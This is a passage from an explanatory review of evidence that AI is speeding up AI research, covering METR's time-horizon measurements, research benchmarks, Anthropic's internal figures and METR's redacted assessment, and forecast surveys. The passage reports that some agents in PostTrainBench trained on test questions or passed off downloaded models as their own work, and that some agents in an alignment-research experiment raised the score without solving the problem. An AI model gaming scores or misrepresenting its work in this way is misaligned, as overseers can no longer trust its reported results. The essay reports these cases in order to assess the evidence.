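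So far there is no sign of the slowdown some observers expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning. The slowdown could still happen in 2027.

### How far to trust the numbers

The level of any single horizon is much less certain than the trend. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable alternative assumptions and found that most of them lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry altered the data so that the model passed all of them, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on short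 tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which could otherwise have explained the drop. Most of the drop comes from a few problems about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Barry suspects that it simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

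The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. Barry calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times probably rank that high partly because their times are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. His rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but he cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

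Most of these errors affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task took half as long as METR believes, every horizon would be half as long, and the time between doublings would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR's strongest experts did the hardest tasks. The public data are not enough to check this.

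Doublings of an AI system's time horizon do not necessarily represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily after that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

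This could explain some of the fast growth since 2023, when the best horizons were passing through the flat stretch, but it cannot explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes about nine months later, a doubling every 110 to 115 days. This compares only two models, but the rate is much faster than the long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days.

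### Tests of AI research

Most of METR's tasks involve software work, but the feedback loop needs agents that can do AI research. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early test of this ability. It contains seven open-ended research engineering problems, and human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high.

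RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. METR's time-horizon tasks include five of its problems, each with a pass mark. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of the five every time and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed those four in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, covers a larger part of the job. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. An agent gets a small raw model, one high-end graphics chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark by any method it chooses. The test uses all 28 combinations of four raw models and seven benchmarks. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions the original developers post-trained.

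The developers had far more time and compute than the agents, so the comparison is not an equal one. They were also making a general assistant, while the agent could aim at one benchmark, which sometimes worked in the agent's favour. On a benchmark that tested whether a model could call software tools correctly, one agent brought a small Google model to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and presenting it as their own work. An automated research programme that rewards a score would have to catch all such cheating to avoid building on improvements that do not exist.

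Agents have done better than people on at least one research problem. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), in which agents independently found better solutions to a problem in AI safety. The problem is how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the strong model's advantage over the weak model that remains when it is trained under the weak model's supervision. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it keeps 15 of the 20 percentage points, and the score is 0.75.

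Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, scored 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The margin was large and the research question was real, but Anthropic had picked a question with a single number to improve, and even so, some agents found ways to raise the number without solving the problem. The best method worked well on new mathematics problems and less well on programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own production models.

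That last result matters most for the feedback loop, because an agent's discovery contributes to the next generation of models only if it still works in the large models that companies train. The test used very small models. Uncertainty about whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale also makes compute bottlenecks hard to estimate.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system that automates a whole research project. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own manuscript. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, which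 seems right. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, people chose which three papers to send, and reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting rather than whether anyone will use the result to build a better model.

Researchers often have to find out why an experiment went wrong, and OpenAI includes debugging problems of this kind in its own tests. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some that experienced researchers can solve, although the researchers may need hours or days. So a model near the top of METR's chart can still fail problems well within its supposed time horizon.

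### Judgement

Tests that depend on judgement give mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In METR's November update, however, agents designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

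These findings are compatible. Choosing the better of two ideas is a small task whose answer eventually becomes known, so developers can train models on past cases. Designing an evaluation requires coming up with something worth doing, which nobody can score automatically. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt immediately. A main use of the new METR tasks is helping to find out how much of the skill gained there carries over to open-ended work.

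The newest models have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, but much of the work is similar, since both involve deciding what to measure and whether a result is believable.

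### Why passing a test is worth less than it sounds

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The models of the time could already do tasks of about an hour in METR's test, so a model could do well on that test without speeding up experts who knew their code well.

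This result is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, and it published the figures in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR also acknowledged that the experiment was becoming unreliable, because some developers refused to take part without AI and others held back tasks they expected AI to help with most. The missing developers and tasks probably made the measured gain too small. METR thought developers were likely faster with AI by then, but could not say by how much, and began to redesign the study.

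Agents do better on tests than in real work partly because of how the tests are scored. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its change gets through the project's automatic tests. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such projects reviewed changes that had passed and would have rejected about half of them. Code can pass every test and still break something else, ignore the project's conventions or be hard for the next person to understand. METR does not present this as a hard limit on what agents can do, since in real work an agent can revise its code in response to a reviewer's comments. But the score overstates the share of bugs an agent can fix unaided.

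Success rates also don't measure how much time is lost when agents fail. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and the researcher has to do the work from scratch whenever it fails. If checking the agent's result takes one hour, the researcher spends six hours on average, one on checking and five on doing the work after failures. If checking takes five hours, the average is ten hours and the agent saves no time. With an 80% success rate, the averages fall to three and seven hours. Agents are therefore most useful where their mistakes are easy to spot, and they can improve a lot in METR's test without saving much time on work that is hard to check.

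In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measures included whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether small changes in wording worsen its performance, and how well its confidence predicts whether it is right.

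METR's own data support the same conclusion, at least up to early 2026. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons had been growing more slowly than the 50% ones since o3. Some of this difference may come from noisy task lengths, which lower the 80% horizon and raise the best models' 50% horizon. Barry's corrections narrow the gap, but most of it remains. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

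Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models perform far better on tests than in real work. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's published figures for the length of tasks their models complete in real internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

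A gap of this size is less damaging to METR than Naam's title suggests. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Whether the gap is growing matters more. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the test results will become a steadily worse guide to what agents can do inside a company. However, this is only four months of data from one company, and people may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hold down the measured success rate.

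### From finished tasks to faster research

Agents' ability to do well-specified work with checkable results has grown very quickly, and this growth appears with any reasonable choice of tasks or curve. But none of these tests measures whether AI research as a whole is speeding up. An agent in METR's test gets a problem that somebody else has chosen and defined, and in *PostTrainBench* it gets its own chip. At an AI company, someone first has to notice that the problem is worth solving, and researchers then have to compete for the compute to run the experiment.

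The tests can also make agents look less useful than they are. They usually measure one agent on one task, but a company can run thousands of agents at once and try ideas that would never have been worth a researcher's time. The nine copies of Opus 4.6 did not each have to be a good researcher to beat two people. A trial that compares the time spent on a fixed list of tasks also leaves out work that people take on only because AI has reduced the effort it takes.

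A trial of research as a whole would have to give AI agents to some teams, withhold them from comparable teams, and compare the models each group produced months later. Companies are unlikely to withhold agents from their own researchers for that long, and METR's difficulties with its second trial suggest that many researchers would refuse to work without them. The remaining evidence has to come from the records of companies that did not assign agents at random and whose staff, compute and methods all change at the same time.

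## What is observed in AI companies and beyond

Company records cover much of what the controlled tests leave out, such as who chooses the problems, how long experiments wait for compute and whether the next model is better. But the companies have a large stake in the dispute, and many of the most detailed public figures come from one of them, Anthropic.

### Who writes the code and who leads the research

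Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, its Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic put the share at over 80% for May 2026, and at over 90% for September in an October securities filing that Infobae reported. Engineers merged about the same number of lines a day from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. The filing puts the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times.

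An engineer can let Claude write all the code and still make all the decisions, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that counts as led by Claude. If the models overrate Claude's role, the shares are too high, but the rise could still be real if they overrated it equally in both months.

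Claude's share can also rise without people doing less. If staff led 100 pieces of work in February and 100 in August, and Claude led an extra 35 in August, its share that month would be 35 out of 135, or 26%. The effect on progress would depend on how useful the extra 35 were. Anthropic describes extra work of this kind from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the errors would probably have remained.

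Anthropic uses Claude as a judge in other measurements too. In one, it judges whether Claude clearly completed a user's coding task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another measurement uses 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and that of its best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The increase is evidence that newer models have improved on older ones, but the comparison does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers,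 because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher's choice had gone badly.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. It had earlier reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to coding agents. This heavier use suggests that staff find the agents worthwhile, but it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

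### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Agents may write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers also ask for programs they would never have thought worth writing by hand. They also still have to wait for training runs, however good the code is.

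Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If the new lines are as useful and concise as the old ones, he finds that all the standard economic models he considers put the gain in a researcher's total output above twofold, from coding agents alone. A simple formula illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to

code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

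With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If three-quarters of the code is padding, useful code has only doubled and output has risen by 26%. Kwa cites wordy and barely useful code as reasons for doubt, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. With 45 times the code, the formula gives a 3.6-fold gain, but the jump from 8 to 45 between one quarter and the next is probably due largely to changes in how much code engineers let agents produce.

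Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI most on the tasks it makes easiest, which are not always the most important ones. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the value estimates.

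The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the feedback loop comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if the figure applied to everything staff do, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have its staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considered a gain that large very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May 2026, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the real gain at about 1.6-fold. Todd estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute.

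METR had also criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and because people struggle to judge such gains accurately. A few months later, METR was able to examine how fast the models themselves were improving.

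### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms on which METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

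The data included models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to test these models itself, but it learned when each became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that those dates are useful because a list of public releases gives a misleading picture of the pace inside a company. A model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

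Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

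This acceleration is larger than some well-informed observers expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and considers the finding consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

### How the index works

METR's public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combined nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale that can compare models across many years. A model needs scores on at least four of these benchmarks to be placed on the scale.

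The method, called item response theory, gives each model an ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and a computer looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 should score about 73%, one with 180 about 95%, and one with 190 about 98%. The last ten points of ability make hardly any difference to the score, so a benchmark that models have nearly mastered says little about which of them is better.

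The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that this method can place two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, to data, mostly from Epoch, on about 300 models. Few results connect the two sets, and the companion notes, *Epoch AI*, warn that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index is the better guide to the skills that matter for the feedback loop.

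In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. As Brinsa notes, other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

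The assumptions matter so much because benchmark scores show which tasks are harder but not how much harder. Someone therefore has to decide how far apart to place the tasks on the scale. Placing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent progress look faster, because the newest models are at the top of the scale. The problem gets worse as models master more of Anthropic's benchmarks, because fewer tasks remain on which the best models score differently.

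When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to public benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the broader comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

The pace may have changed, or the models may have made one large jump with Mythos, the more powerful family of models that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to allow for both possibilities and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. METR's unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, because they continue the faster trend after it.

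| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's version, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times, after the jump |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

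All these estimates are above 1, but the lowest would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. They also concern tasks whose answers a computer or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not by itself show that AI is driving AI research, because progress had already accelerated by a similar amount before agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. It links the acceleration to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

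In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments with entries up to November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) uses this history to challenge the usual reading of METR's result. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and nobody attributed it to coding agents. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. So each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

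That would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since their earlier progress already contains OpenAI's acceleration. It is also partly compatible with METR's own account. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The disagreement is about whether AI assistance became the main cause during the year or the first cause is still operating. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot settle this from the public report.

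METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But that leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait for it. Doubling progress with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and compute is enough. Tadepalli calculates that when compute grows too, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

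Whether to credit AI with the effect of that extra compute depends on the question. When asking whether agents are an early step towards the singularity, it matters what caused the increase, and the agents helped cause all of it if Anthropic bought the chips because its agents could make good use of them. When asking whether the acceleration can sustain itself, it matters that the chips came from outside the feedback loop, because the pace would drop if the company could not keep buying more.

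Hiring may also have contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much AI would have to help each researcher to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose capability grows by 4 units a year, 2 from better algorithms and 2 from larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster, reaching 8 units a year requires 6 from algorithms, three times as much as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour, because progress grows with the square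 root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls in October, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. There is also reason to doubt the calculated figure, because Greenblatt's estimate for the spring was 1.6-fold. If both figures are right, the help researchers get from AI grew about sixfold in roughly half a year. Models improved a great deal over that time, but it is at least as plausible that part of the acceleration came from something else, such as more compute for experiments.

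METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that was clearly holding back further acceleration.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.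 METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

The redactions affect some of the report's claims more than others. The public can examine the acceleration on Anthropic's index, and several people have already drawn different trend lines through it. But readers mostly have to trust METR on the two findings that matter most for the feedback loop: how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and the absence of bottlenecks. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle them either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

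An earlier document shows how much redactions can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold so far. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it judged that the public version understated what was happening overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but "less than 2" gives readers a very different impression from "about 1.97".

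METR did not control the scope of its investigation either. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives it a reason to be cautious, although in this case it criticised the redactions openly.

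### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries that anyone can check should be arriving faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records avoid two problems with company data, which companies can redact and which can depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

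Discoveries may also rise because more people are searching, because companies use more compute, or because a new model quickly clears a backlog of neglected problems. Suppose 1,000 old problems are within a new model's reach and it solves 800 of them in its first year. Equally good models would have only 200 left to solve in the second year. The spike would show that the model was capable, but the rate of discovery would fall again unless better models brought new problems within reach.

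In cybersecurity, AI may be creating a backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Fixing such flaws is now slower than finding them, so discoveries have risen much faster than security has improved.

In mathematics, people have directed AI to very different degrees. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited an OpenAI model with all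 the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

By contrast, people had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic published its computer-checked proof in September. Dozens of agents turned the existing argument into a form that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, this took 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

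The first two results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know, but weaker evidence for the feedback loop. Both problems resemble the tasks agents do best on in tests, because somebody had already stated them precisely and a proof is either right or wrong. Also, an algorithm for connecting networks improves AI only if it, or the skill that produced it, helps to build the next model.

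### Growth and jobs

A transition that affected the whole economy would eventually appear in national statistics. World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. In the global versions of the singularity that Sandberg describes, the doubling time would fall to years or months. Employment could change just as drastically once AI workers became cheaper than people at most jobs.

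US employment figures do not look like that. HRD America reported an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026, with hiring stalled and 6,000 fewer jobs than the month before. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that data-centre-related construction employment is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI infrastructure may so far have supported more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

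White-collar work looks more unusual. As Axios reported in November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that companies never made, so layoff counts miss it. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, and Vinge listed the automation of increasingly high-level jobs among his symptoms of an approaching singularity. But when the decline began, the best models could complete only tasks of a few minutes in METR's tests, so AI is unlikely to explain the early part, though it may explain more of the later part.

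Markets close to AI might react earlier. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration may come from a change in each company's share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up.

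The price of compute is a more direct signal. If AI systems could do the work of skilled employees, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. Todd notes that renting a high-end chip cost about $2 an hour in the spring of 2026, compared with about $50 an hour for typical US white-collar labour. The rental price had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Growing demand for AI workers could explain the rise, but so could a temporary shortage of chips after the sudden success of coding agents. The price was also still far below what companies could justify paying if the chips could fully replace office workers.

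These figures are weak evidence against the view that AI agents are an early step towards the singularity, because AI research employs few people and could speed up for some time before the rest of the economy changed. But anyone who says that a global transition has already arrived should be able to show much larger changes in growth or employment.

### Joint causes and interested reporters

Even complete access to Anthropic's records would not settle how much credit AI deserves for faster research. Suppose new staff make research 1.41 times as fast and AI does the same, so that together they double the pace. AI accounts for 41% of the increase if one counts it first (from 1 to 1.41) and 59% if one counts it second (from 1.41 to 2), and neither order is more correct. AI, hiring and compute for experiments probably all make one another more useful in this way, so a figure such as METR's 80%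 depends partly on how one divides their joint effect.

AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much their research is speeding up, so readers cannot simply discount every claim by the same amount. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But reporting a large acceleration also invites regulation and may trigger a company's own safety commitments. The public version of the August risk report made the acceleration look smaller, which suggests that the incentive to understate can be stronger.

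Outside observers can be fairly confident that AI now does a large part of the work at Anthropic, and somewhat less confident that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025. METR, which has had access that almost nobody else has had, offers as its best guess that the use of AI caused most of this faster improvement. That explanation is more plausible now than it was in the spring. But training methods also changed around the same time, and staff and compute for experiments increased. The public evidence is not enough to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of using AI.

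## Surveys, forecasts and their record

Published forecasts for AI that can do nearly everything people do range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that range is real disagreement, but much of it comes from how organisers choose respondents and word questions. The large surveys ask about milestones that could come shortly before the singularity, or that could pass without any runaway growth, so their results are not forecasts of when the singularity will happen.

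### A 70-year gap in one survey

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But 774 of the participants answered a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

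These dates contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than 2047. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because participants were asked to consider only feasibility and to ignore jobs such as jury service, in which being human is itself an advantage. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording of the questions changed what participants thought about. Before giving a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. This probably brought to mind jobs that are hard to automate, which participants could easily overlook if they treated "every task" as a question about general progress.

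*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes an earlier survey of 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, who gave even odds that labour would be fully automated within 122 years, or by around 2138. As in the later surveys, this was much later than their date for machines that could do every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, and the date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, but a product launch is weak evidence about the 2160s. An even-odds date in the next century is better read as meaning "not soon" than as a forecast of a particular year.

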